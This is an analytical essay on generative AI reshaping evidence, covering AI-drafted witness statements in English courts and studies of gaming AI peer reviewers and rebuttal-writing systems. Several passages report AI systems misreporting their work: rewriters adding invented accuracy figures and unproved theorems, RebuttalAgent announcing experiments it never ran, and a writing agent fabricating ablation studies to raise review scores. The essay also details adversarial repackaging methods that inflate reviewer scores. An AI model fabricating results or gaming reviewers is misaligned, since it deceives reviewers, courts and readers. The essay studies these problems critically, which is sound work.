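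The courts were worried about other people shaping a witness's evidence before generative AI. The general rule is that a statement should be in the witness's own words where practicable. Practice Direction 57AC, which governs trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, also discourages lawyers from asking leading questions when they take a statement and requires a lawyer who helped prepare it to sign a certificate. A lawyer may do most of the drafting, but the content should not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said. The Civil Justice Council found it hard to see how AI could help write such a statement, beyond transcription, without defeating the direction's purpose.

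An AI tool can leave a witness's doubts out of a statement, as in this invented case. A furniture maker sues a haulage company over a rain-soaked delivery, and they dispute whether the lorry's cover was torn when it reached the warehouse. A warehouse worker tells the furniture maker's solicitor, "I think it was torn when it came in. It was getting dark, though. I could be mixing it up with Tuesday's lorry." The solicitor gives her notes to an AI tool and asks for a clear statement that will stand up to cross-examination. The tool writes, "When the lorry arrived on Wednesday 4 March, I saw that its cover was torn." The worker reads it, thinks this is more or less what he said, and signs.

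The new sentence may be true, and the worker didn't lie. But the haulage company's barrister can't learn from it that the light was poor or that there was a second lorry. If she had read the original words, she would have asked for Tuesday's delivery records. She can still ask the worker how sure he is, but by then he has read the confident version several times and may answer just as confidently. The new wording makes his statement easier to defend, but it doesn't make it any more likely that the cover was torn on Wednesday.

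The damage goes beyond one case if the practice becomes common. Suppose that of 100 witnesses, 50 are sure of what they saw and 45 of those are right, while the other 50 are hesitant and 30 of those are right. A judge who reads their own words can trust the sure witnesses 90% and the hesitant ones 60%. If AI makes all 100 sound sure, only 75 of the 100 confident statements are right. A judge who doesn't know about the rewriting will trust the hesitant witnesses too much, and a judge who does know will have to trust the sure witnesses less, including those whose solicitors never changed their words. The loss is greater the better hesitation predicts error, and there would be no such loss if sure and hesitant witnesses were right equally often.

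### A statement written to make a judge weep

Respondents to the Council's consultation feared that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to the summary published in July 2026. Two months later the Court of Appeal dealt with a blatant example in a criminal case, *R v Gibson*. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the "most impactful" victim statement possible. He told it that the statement should meet the test for a higher category of harm, aim for the longest sentence and make a judge weep.

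The statement drew on things the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had noticed this and relied on only a few facts from the interview, such as that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The court found that the statement had not lengthened the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed. It called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said nobody should rely on a statement prepared in this way in a criminal case.

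The judge's caution worked here, but the officer had asked for extravagant prose, which is easy to notice. The warehouse worker's one plain sentence would not have made a judge cautious. The Council's proposals cover only civil cases, but Dolan and Hill argue that the court's view should apply in every kind of court.

### Experts

An expert witness gives an opinion based on specialist knowledge, and much of that opinion can be tested without relying on the expert's memory. For example, another engineer can repeat a calculation. The interim report therefore accepted that an expert's evidence could properly include AI-generated material, provided the expert identified and explained it. Its concern was undisclosed use. In *Kohls v Ellison*, decided by a federal court in Minnesota in January 2025, an expert had used AI to draft his report and accidentally submitted misinformation. The interim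 report also cites a survey by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, in which 20% of 525 experts said they had used AI in that role.

Disclosing AI use helps the other side decide what to check in an expert's report, though it doesn't by itself make the report more accurate. When the other side can check a report better, the judge's acceptance of it gives better reason to trust it. If an expert says that AI chose the 40 comparable properties behind a valuation, the opposing expert can examine how it chose them. The opposing expert would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that AI was used. The most useful part of the proposal on experts is therefore the final report's requirement that disclosure be detailed enough to allow effective testing.

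A UK judge has already told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, according to a November article (So, 2026). The instruction is in line with the Council's recommendation, but it doesn't change the declaration the rules require experts to sign.

### Rules elsewhere

New South Wales also treats argument and evidence differently, but its rules are stricter for both. According to the Council's interim report, the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23 requires every affidavit or witness statement to state that AI was not used to generate its content. A party can ask the court for permission to use AI on an attachment to a statement, but only in exceptional cases and after giving details of the planned use. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but they must then confirm in the document that every authority they cite exists, is accurate and is relevant.

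That confirmation deals with invented cases, which the English proposals leave to lawyers' existing duties. Some American courts have the same concern. The federal court for northern Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, and one magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also wants to know which passages AI wrote and which tool was used. Singapore's courts don't require a declaration in advance but may ask for one.

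Northern Ireland has moved faster than England. Its Lady Chief Justice signed a practice direction on 23 November 2026 that takes effect on 6 January 2027. Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI* confirms that it covers civil cases from the magistrates' courts upwards. People may use AI without permission, but those who prepare arguments must verify them, and witnesses and experts must make declarations. Keers welcomes most of the direction but worries that people without lawyers have the same duties and fewer means of meeting them.

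### Objections to the declarations

A declaration is easy to sign but difficult to check. A co-chair of a working group for the Michigan Courts (2024) was sceptical of disclosure rules for this reason, and because the ordinary software that lawyers and courts use already contains generative AI. The English interim report acknowledges that unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses, a statement prepared with AI may mislead without anyone being able to show how. A duty to keep the recording would probably help more in the warehouse case than the declaration would, because the haulage company's barrister could ask for the statement to be compared with the recording, if the court allowed it. Such recordings would also raise difficult questions, since what a client's witness tells a solicitor is often confidential.

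The declaration may still help with people who are careless rather than dishonest. A solicitor who had never thought of asking an AI to "make this clearer" as changing the evidence might reconsider if her witness had to sign a declaration about it. The interim report excluded the deliberate use of AI to create false evidence, which courts can already punish, up to contempt proceedings.

For lawyers' arguments, the working group largely accepts the objection about ordinary software. It says in its interim report that it may soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer has used AI, and that declarations could lead to more questions and delay. For witness statements, it tried to avoid this problem by exempting spelling and grammar correction, transcription, formatting and accessibility software. But the exemption can cover edits that matter, because a transcription tool that tidies speech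 may delete an "I think" or a false start.

Asking about the result avoids having to classify software, but it relies on the vague word "influencing". Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* said that nobody knows what counts as influencing evidence, and that routine preparation and research might be covered. Suppose AI puts 300 emails into order and the warehouse worker reads the timeline before he gives his account. The tool wrote none of his statement, but it may have affected what he remembers. Reading the word broadly would make honest witnesses afraid to sign, but a narrow reading would ignore a real way of changing testimony. A lawyer quoted in Out-Law News' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* had already asked for precision in February.

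The hardest objection to answer is that human lawyers were polishing witness statements long before AI. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* in 2013, a judge struck out parts of a statement that argued the case instead of giving evidence. The interim report answers that the existing rules restrict people too. It says that improving a witness's wording, with or without AI, seems to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits. That answer works for the Business and Property Courts, where a lawyer has to sign a certificate anyway. In other civil courts the own-words rule applies, but no lawyer has to certify that she followed it. A solicitor there could change "I think it was torn" to "I saw that it was torn" by hand, and the worker could still truthfully declare that AI had not influenced his evidence.

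## Papers that AI reviewers score higher without better science

England may soon ask witnesses to declare that AI did not shape their evidence, but scientists are mostly free to have AI rewrite their papers. They can also rehearse more realistically than lawyers. While Neal Katyal's system could only imitate Justice Barrett, an author submitting to a conference that uses an AI model as a reviewer may be able to buy access to the same model, collect its objections and try new versions of the paper until one scores well.

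### Trials at conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, where volunteer referees score each submission. The number of submissions has grown faster than the number of referees, so organisers have begun to test whether AI can help. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes several trials. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI system commented on referees' reviews, and 27% of the referees who received comments updated their reviews. In 2026, AAAI, a general AI conference, provided AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. People surveyed about the AAAI trial preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors in the papers, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of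 their own.

Two other conferences were running experiments in mid-2026. NeurIPS randomly assigned referees to work unaided or with one of two kinds of AI help, and senior referees then rated the reviews without knowing what AI help, if any, each referee had. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, showed authors an AI review only after they had responded to the human reviews, so it had no part in the decision.

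At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written research, three AI models scored each paper, and human experts looked at those that scored above 4.0 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*). Many referees also use AI outside official trials. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as wholly AI-generated.

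### Adversarial repackaging

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, measured how far an author could raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. They call their method adversarial repackaging. It uses only presentation-only revisions, and to enforce this they divided each paper into three zones:

- The free zone contains the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The system could rewrite these, but could not add scientific claims that the original paper did not support.
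- The limited zone contains the description of the methods and the analysis of the results. The system could rephrase or reorganise this text but had to keep the facts.
- The fixed zone contains the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results, which the system could not change.

The process starts with an AI writing three reviews of the original paper under ICLR's official guidelines. An AI agent reads them, picks out the recurring complaints and praise, and chooses edits from a list of more than 20 kinds. It revises the paper and gets three new reviews. Another model compares these with the original reviews and estimates whether the praise has grown and the criticism has softened. The system keeps the new version only if the reviews have become more favourable overall and the version beats the best one so far. Otherwise it goes back to the best one and tries something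 else. The process runs for at most eight rounds.

The agent is in much the same position as the analyst with her five objections to the bus-lane report, except that it can't go back to the data. If the reviewer complains that the authors tested their method on too few datasets, the agent isn't allowed to add one. The experiment therefore shows how much an author can gain just by making a paper easier to defend, but not how often real authors, given the same reviews, would repackage a paper rather than run the missing experiment.

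Yang and colleagues used more than 500 preprints posted up to April 2026. They chose unpublished papers so that the AI reviewers were less likely to have been trained on them, and left out very weak and very strong ones. The reviewers were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and newer models have since surpassed all three.

| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Gain | Papers that gained at least one point |
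|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

Averaged over the three reviewers, scores rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point, which the researchers defined as success. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The average repackaged paper therefore remained below the threshold with both Claude models, though some papers rose above it.

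Repackaging raised a paper's score by about as much as the average gap between accepted and rejected papers. Yang and colleagues measured that gap by running the three models on 64 past ICLR submissions. The models scored the accepted papers 0.9 to 1.2 points higher on average than the rejected ones.

Random variation in the scores explains little of this. When the same model reviewed the same paper three times, its scores had an average standard deviation of between 0.10 and 0.28. Choosing the best-scoring of several versions does exaggerate the gain somewhat, because the top score may be partly luck. A better check is to score the papers with a reviewer whose judgements played no part in the revision. On a subset of papers, the average gain was 1.42 points with the reviewer that had guided the revision and 0.88 with a different one, but both were closely related Claude models. When a Claude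 model guided the revision and GPT-5-mini did the scoring, or the other way round, the gain averaged only about 0.57, and in one pairing it was 0.13. Much of the improvement was specific to one reviewer or its family, but some of it carried over to a reviewer from a different company.

### Compared with ordinary revision

On a smaller set of papers, the researchers compared their system with three simpler methods.

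| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one round of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed list of common improvements | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Adversarial repackaging | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The third method is the closest to what a diligent author might do with AI feedback. It used as many rounds and reviews as the full system, but it didn't adapt its edits to particular criticisms and had no rule for discarding versions that the reviewer scored lower. It still achieved more than half of the full system's gain. An author could get much of that gain without any plan to deceive, by revising in the usual ways and checking the reviews.

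Yang and colleagues say that ordinary polishing does not explain their results, but they didn't test a version of the system that only polished. They instead measured how often rounds with each kind of edit produced a new best version of the paper. Rounds that included local polishing did so 27.8% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% for all rounds, while rounds that rewrote the comparison with earlier research did so 49.3% of the time. These percentages don't isolate the effect of each edit, because a round often combined several and the agent chose them in response to the reviews. But they suggest that changing what a paper appears to contribute matters more than tidying its sentences.

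### One paper before and after

The researchers followed one paper in detail. It proposes a way to measure how well a method compresses complex data into a few dimensions, and tests the measure on five such methods using two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the original a 3, which is a rejection, and listed six weaknesses. It gave the repackaged version a 6, although the datasets, the methods and every numerical result were the same.

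| Original criticism | What the revision did | Criticism in the new review |
|---|---|---|
| Only two datasets | Described them as covering complementary conditions | Softened, and the description reappeared as praise |
| No comparison with similar measures | Explained why one such comparison would be impractical | Softened |
| Theory not rigorously established | Restated a known result as a formal proposition | Softened |
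| No analysis of computing cost | Added a discussion of it | Gone |
| Results closely match those of an existing measure | Argued that the two measures complement each other | Gone |
| No clear guidance for users | Expanded the discussion | Gone, and the review now praised the paper's practical use |

The reviewer first said that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The revised paper called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", as though the authors had picked them to cover different conditions. The new review repeated the phrase and praised the "comprehensive experimental validation", though it still listed the two datasets as a weakness, in milder terms. If the authors had chosen the datasets for their differences, saying so would have given the reviewer useful information. But the explanation was added only after the criticism, and a reviewer couldn't tell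 that from the finished paper.

The revision also conceded some limitations that the original review had not mentioned. The new review listed two new weaknesses, both among those limitations. Yang and colleagues think these concessions redirected the reviewer's criticism away from the original problems. One example can't establish that, because the old complaints may have disappeared for other reasons. But the concessions resemble the bus-lane analyst's admission of a rounding slip more than the disclosures in the mock trials, where the damaging evidence would have come out anyway.

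The researchers' claim that the revision resolved none of the six weaknesses seems too harsh. By their own account, the revision added an analysis of computing cost, which answers at least part of the complaint that the paper had none. Better guidance for users could also be a real improvement, and it needs no new data. The claim is much better supported for the datasets and the missing comparison, where the reviewer softened its criticism although the authors had done no further work.

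The paper's scores for contribution, soundness and presentation each rose from 2 to 3 out of 4. New wording might be expected to affect the presentation score, but the higher scores for contribution and soundness are harder to justify.

### Easier to impress than to convince

Across all the papers, the revisions increased praise more reliably than they reduced criticism. The judge model rated comments on a paper's strengths as more favourable in 86.1% of rounds, and criticism as milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three reviewers, so these percentages are less independent than the researchers suggest. In a separate check on human reviews, though, it usually identified the more critical of two reviews.

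The researchers don't establish why attempts to answer criticism so often backfired. Explaining why an experiment is missing may just draw attention to its absence. In 15.8% of the rounds in which the score went up, the criticism also became more severe, so a conference organiser who reads the list of weaknesses may learn something they couldn't learn from the score.

Repackaging also had a limit. When a paper's main problem was a concrete gap in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, scores tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just below the acceptance threshold. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The reviewers gave some weight to missing evidence, and running the missing experiment may still have been the surest way to raise these papers' scores.

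### Does clearer writing deserve some of the gain?

Some of the gain may be deserved, since clearer writing can help a reviewer recognise sound research. Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that their reviewers also treated better presentation as better science, and the praise for the two datasets supports their argument.

Li, Zhang and colleagues rewrote only the abstracts of papers. When their rewrites succeeded, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. The rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals, by a measure based on how well GPT-2 XL, an older language model, could predict the words. Predictable text isn't necessarily clear, so this is only weak evidence that clarity played no part. A good abstract may also help a reviewer recognise a contribution that was already in the paper.

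To check whether the repackaged papers still made the same claims, Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of original and repackaged papers without telling them which was which. By the researchers' threshold, only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97, where 1 means partly different or unclear. The researchers attribute the low score to changes in framing and consider the science unchanged.

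But narrowing or broadening a paper's claims can make them more or less accurate even if the data don't change. The system's list of edits included both stating a paper's contribution more strongly and trimming excessive claims. Some papers may therefore have deserved their higher scores, while others may have deserved a lower score than before. The researchers didn't report how often the edits strengthened or trimmed claims.

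They suggest that an AI reviewer should judge soundness from the methods and results first and the writing separately afterwards, so that a better-written paper could earn credit for its writing without getting a higher mark for its science. They also want conferences to test AI reviewers on revisions that change only a paper's presentation before relying on them. They admit that nobody can tell clarification from manipulation by reading the text alone, because the same sentence about a paper's novelty may be fair for one paper and false for another.

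### Cheaper rewrites

One round of revision can be enough to raise a paper's score. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and one AI review of it, and asked for a single rewrite that would score higher. They call this paper laundering. They tested it on 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, using four versions of the instructions, two models as rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three as reviewers (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Laundering one paper cost about $0.25.

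This is weaker evidence about presentation than the repackaging study provides, because the rewriting model could change the content. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a new theorem with no proof in the original. An author who submitted either of these two papers without checking it would be presenting fabricated results in a paper that scored higher but was less correct.

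Baumann and colleagues also argue that AI reviewers make a different kind of mistake from human ones. Human referees disagree so much that an author who learns to please one has little reason to expect the same trick to work on the next. AI models tend to agree with one another, so one rewrite can please many of them. In the study's sample, the scores of two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human referees of the same paper. The correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15, about the same as between two humans, so that figure alone doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse.

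Li, Zhang and colleagues changed even less of each paper, only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of the text of a typical conference submission. They tried rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, rewriting it from a summary of the paper, and overclaiming. The test set was 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half by AI, and the reviewers were GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A change counted as a success only if eight new reviews were significantly better than eight old ones at the 5% level.

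At least one of the three approaches succeeded on about 38% of papers. On those papers, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers on which every approach failed, so they aren't comparable with the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues report for all papers. Three attempts at a 5% test would also produce some successes by luck, on up to about 14% of papers if the attempts were independent. The method clearly works on some papers, but on fewer than 38% if luck accounts for some of the successes.

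The method did worse on 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, which are longer and had already passed human review. It succeeded with 20% of them when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 5% when GPT 5.4 Mini was. The 5% is one paper, which is what chance would produce. For conference papers, the whole process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

At these prices, a researcher who would never pay a consultant to reword an abstract twenty times may let a program do it overnight. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that a much larger budget succeeded on a paper where their normal method had failed, so well-funded authors could have an advantage.

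### Invented papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had performed, with made-up data and figures, whereas the papers in the experiments above began as real research. The researchers tried five ways of making the papers convincing, including reporting spectacular improvements and comparing the invented method only with weak rivals. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores.

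They ran the same reviewers on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to decide which scores counted as acceptance. They set a strict threshold that would accept about 32% of submissions, close to the conference's own rate, and a looser one at which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by humans. Papers reporting spectacular improvements did best, with acceptance rates of 82.0% at the looser threshold and 67.0% at the strict one. The least successful approach still reached 49.0% and 32.0%.

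Even the least successful fabricated papers therefore did about as well as real submissions at the strict threshold. Suppose a conference received equal numbers of real papers and fabricated ones of the most successful kind, and accepted 32% of the real papers and 67% of the fabricated ones. Only about 32% of accepted papers would be real (0.32 / (0.32 + 0.67)), compared with 50% of submissions. A real conference would receive far fewer fabrications, but acceptance would still be evidence that a paper was fabricated.

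The AI reviewers sometimes flagged concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Among the papers with spectacular improvements, o3 flagged 38.4% and gave a third of those an accepting score. The model o4-mini flagged fewer than 5% and gave all of those an accepting score, though that was only a handful of papers.

Jiang and colleagues then told the AI reviewers to look for fabrication in a mix of 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers on which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best of the three models correctly classified 67% of the papers as real or fabricated, and the other two did no better than chance. The researchers recommend requiring a senior human reviewer's approval for any paper with an integrity warning, whatever its score. The warnings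 would then affect decisions, but senior reviewers would have a lot of extra work if the AI flagged many honest papers.

Errors in real papers may have similarly little effect on the score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three AI reviewers, this was less than the normal difference between two reviews of an unchanged paper. *PaperAnchor* takes the quotations as a sign that the models can see the errors. But a reviewer can copy a wrong number into its summary without noticing the contradiction, so a quotation is weaker evidence that the model saw the error than an explicit warning like o3's.

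### Newer reviewers

More recent models are still sensitive to presentation, but the effects are smaller and less predictable. For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues made 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. They varied six features of the writing, one at a time, in opposite directions, such as stating a paper's novelty more boldly or more cautiously, or giving its favourable results more or less emphasis. The five AI reviewers included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

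On average, the versions meant to sound stronger gained 0.16 points and those meant to sound weaker lost 0.14. Emphasising favourable evidence raised scores the most, by up to 0.93 points with one combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions. With other combinations, scores barely rose or even fell. Telling the reviewer to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points but did not make it consistently less sensitive to the wording.

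After rewriting, low AI scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall. If rewriting causes this, it brings the scores of good and bad papers closer together, making the scores less useful for telling the papers apart. Some of the change is probably due to chance, because a paper with an unusually low first score will often score higher the second time even if nobody changes it.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR 2026 papers. All six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, systematically favoured the confident versions, although both versions were meant to contain the same science. Whether the English resembled a native speaker's mattered much less. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words such as "may" per thousand, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions,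 so the reviewers may have been penalising heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence. Either way, it is worrying if an author with uncertain results loses points for saying so, because the cautious wording may be more accurate.

By contrast, *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers on average lowered their scores for papers with added persuasive edits. The paper warns that this average does not show that the reviewers can resist edits chosen strategically. An author can try several edited versions and submit the one that scores highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that edits lower the score by 0.2 points on average but vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of eight independent attempts would then raise the score by about 0.5 points.

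This may also explain why feedback helped so much in Yang and colleagues' repackaging study and so little in the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, where showing the rewriter a review worked no more reliably than asking it to revise again. Yang and colleagues' system could reject a revision that lowered the score and try another. Its advantage may have come less from addressing the reviewer's objections than from retrying until the score was high enough.

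## AI systems that answer reviewers' criticisms

Many conferences have a rebuttal stage, in which authors reply to their reviews before the final decision and reviewers may raise a paper's score in response. Authors can't always revise the paper at this point. At the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, authors had one page for their reply and could change the paper only after acceptance, according to CoRL's *New this year* (2026). The repackaging systems raised scores by rewriting the paper, but a rebuttal tool has to persuade the reviewer with a separate text.

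### One criticism, three replies

Suppose a paper reports that adding a new memory module to a language model raises its accuracy on questions about long documents from 70% to 76%. The model with the module also had an extra week of training. A referee objects that the extra training alone might explain the improvement, because the paper has no control experiment in which the original model gets the extra week without the module.

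The authors could run the control. If the original model reaches 75% after the extra week, the module accounts for about one point of the six, and the authors have to say so in the paper. If the original model stays at 70%, their claim has passed a test it could have failed. The paper becomes sounder in both cases, as long as the authors would have reported either result.

They could instead claim only that the module and the extra week together raise accuracy to 76%, which their evidence supports. That claim is less interesting, and the referee may decide that the paper no longer deserves to be accepted. They would also have to narrow the title and abstract, as with the summary of the bus-lane report.

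Or they could argue the criticism away by replying that the extra training is integral to their method, and that models like theirs usually stop improving well before then. If the paper's appendix contains a graph showing that the original model had stopped improving, pointing to it answers the criticism, because the referee has overlooked evidence. Without a graph or similar evidence, the reply may satisfy the referee, but nobody learns anything new about the module.

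### How RebuttalAgent writes a reply

He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, introduced RebuttalAgent, a system for writing these replies. They describe a rebuttal as a game of incomplete information, since authors don't know what a referee knows or which biases the referee has. The system works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the review into separate criticisms. The researchers checked 100 reviews by hand and found this step 98% accurate.
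2. Software compares each criticism with every paragraph of the paper and retrieves the paragraphs closest in meaning.
3. RebuttalAgent profiles the referee, estimating the likely verdict, attitude, main concern and expertise. It also classifies the criticism, for example as a missing comparison or an unjustified assumption.
4. It writes a plan for the reply, such as conceding one point and defending another.
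5. It writes the reply, using the profile, the plan and the retrieved paragraphs.

The training data came from real conference reviews and the authors' replies. GPT-4.1 divided these into more than 200,000 pairs of criticism and reply, from which He and colleagues selected about 70,000. For each pair, a larger model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 wrote a profile, a plan and a new reply, using the authors' real reply as a guide. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to produce the same kind of output.

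Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote five answers to each criticism, and training favoured those with the highest total reward:

*R* = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × response + 0.3 × diversity

A program scored the format by checking only that the profile, plan and reply were present and labelled. The model from the end of the first training stage scored everything else. It scored the reasoning by comparing the profile and plan with reference versions, and the response on qualities such as persuasiveness, clarity and the correct use of evidence. For diversity, it penalised stock phrases and rigid lists, under instructions to judge style and not technical correctness.

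None of the four parts measures whether the referee's criticism was right. The correct use of evidence comes closest, because a reply that misreports the paper should lose marks. But a reply about the missing control could quote the paper accurately and still not answer the objection. The reasoning score may encourage the model to concede the same points as the reference plan, which helps only if those are the right points to concede. In its instructions, RebuttalAgent's ultimate aim is "strengthening the paper's position for acceptance".

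### What the 18.3% measures

The reported average gain of 18.3% is a rise from 7.96, the score of Qwen3-8B before training, to 9.42 out of 10. The scores come from Rebuttal-RM, a second model that He and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 scored replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the AI-written replies. If a referee raised a paper's score after a reply by its real authors, the researchers treated that reply as high quality and scored it by hand. The measure therefore depends partly on what satisfied referees. Such measures are common, and *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?*, a causal analysis of rebuttals at ICLR, also uses the change in referees' ratings as its outcome.

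The researchers repeated the comparison with other judges, including three experienced researchers who rated replies to 100 criticisms.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B before training | RebuttalAgent | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal-RM | 7.96 | 9.42 | 9.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90 | 9.27 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5 | 6.02 | 7.83 | 8.64 |
| Human researchers | 8.50 | 9.57 | 9.26 |

RebuttalAgent clearly improves on the untrained model with every judge, but its lead over o3 disappears when GPT-5 does the scoring. Rebuttal-RM is a held-out reviewer in the strict sense, because its scores weren't used to train RebuttalAgent. However, it isn't very independent, because it is also built on Qwen3-8B and scores replies by the same criteria as the response part of the reward.

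He and colleagues also trained a version of RebuttalAgent with Rebuttal-RM's scores as the reward. This version scored 9.45 on Rebuttal-RM, slightly higher than the standard version, but the human judges rated it 8.96, well below the standard version's 9.57.

The human ratings are good evidence that RebuttalAgent's replies would please referees. The human judges, like Rebuttal-RM, scored attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. They were not asked to decide whether the referee or the reply was right.

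### The criticisms left out of training

He and colleagues left criticisms that called for new experiments, such as a request to compare a method with a rival, out of the training data. They wanted the model to concentrate on persuasion and argument, and not to learn to invent results. The second reason is a good one, but leaving them out means that the model practised on criticisms that authors can answer with words, and the missing control is not one of those. RebuttalAgent can explain a method better, correct a misreading or suggest a narrower claim, but the research gets sounder only if the authors then act on the criticism.

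The exclusion also doesn't prevent the model from reporting experiments. The constructiveness measure rewards a commitment to revisions and "specific actions taken", and RebuttalAgent can write about such actions but can't carry them out. In one of the researchers' showcase examples, a referee asks how a paper defines its "canonical space", a reference frame for moving shapes, and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replies that the authors have run additional experiments, summarises the results, and says the revised paper gives the details in "Section X.Y".

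He and colleagues present this as a thorough answer and describe the experiments as done, but they show no results from them. RebuttalAgent's inputs are the review, the criticism and passages from the original paper, so it had no obvious source for new findings. The training data may explain the behaviour, because real authors often run experiments during a rebuttal, and a model trained on replies based on theirs could learn to announce results it doesn't have. A filter that looks for requests for experiments might well miss the canonical-space question, although He and colleagues interpret it as "a call for empirical validation".

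In another example, two versions of the system answer the same factual question. A referee asks whether users of an algorithm for causal graphs must start again if they introduce "evidence variables". The version trained without the diversity reward answers yes, and the final version answers no. At least one answer is wrong, and anyone using the algorithm would want to know which. He et al. compare the two only on style, and prefer the final version because it is less repetitive and reads more like a human expert's reply.

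### The case for evidence-based replies

Referees sometimes misread papers, and inexperienced authors may not know how to tell them so. He and colleagues say that a good reply should recognise where a referee may have misunderstood and support every claim with evidence from the paper. They present RebuttalAgent as a guide for new researchers, who should check its output and not let it replace their judgement. The retrieval step suits this purpose well. If the graph that answers the missing-control objection is in an appendix, the system may find it, and a referee who sees it should withdraw the criticism.

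Such replies can keep sound papers from being rejected, but the same training may make RebuttalAgent more persuasive when the referee is right. He and colleagues don't report separate scores for correct and mistaken criticisms, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from clearing up misunderstandings.

A later system has a similar gap. *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) reports that its planner identifies the most feasible direction for a rebuttal with over 98% accuracy. A feasible direction helps an author who has to respond by a deadline, but authors can often find a feasible argument even when the criticism is correct.

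### When a writing system invents the missing experiment

Unlike RebuttalAgent, which only writes, the system that Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* also runs experiments. It starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness, and modifies the method until it performs better than the original. It then tests which parts of the new method matter and writes a paper. AI reviewers based on GPT-4o criticise the draft, and a writing agent revises it.

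An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. When an AI reviewer complained that there were too few of these studies, the writing agent often made some up, which raised the review score. The system could have run real ones at an earlier stage, but the criticism went to an agent whose job was to revise text.

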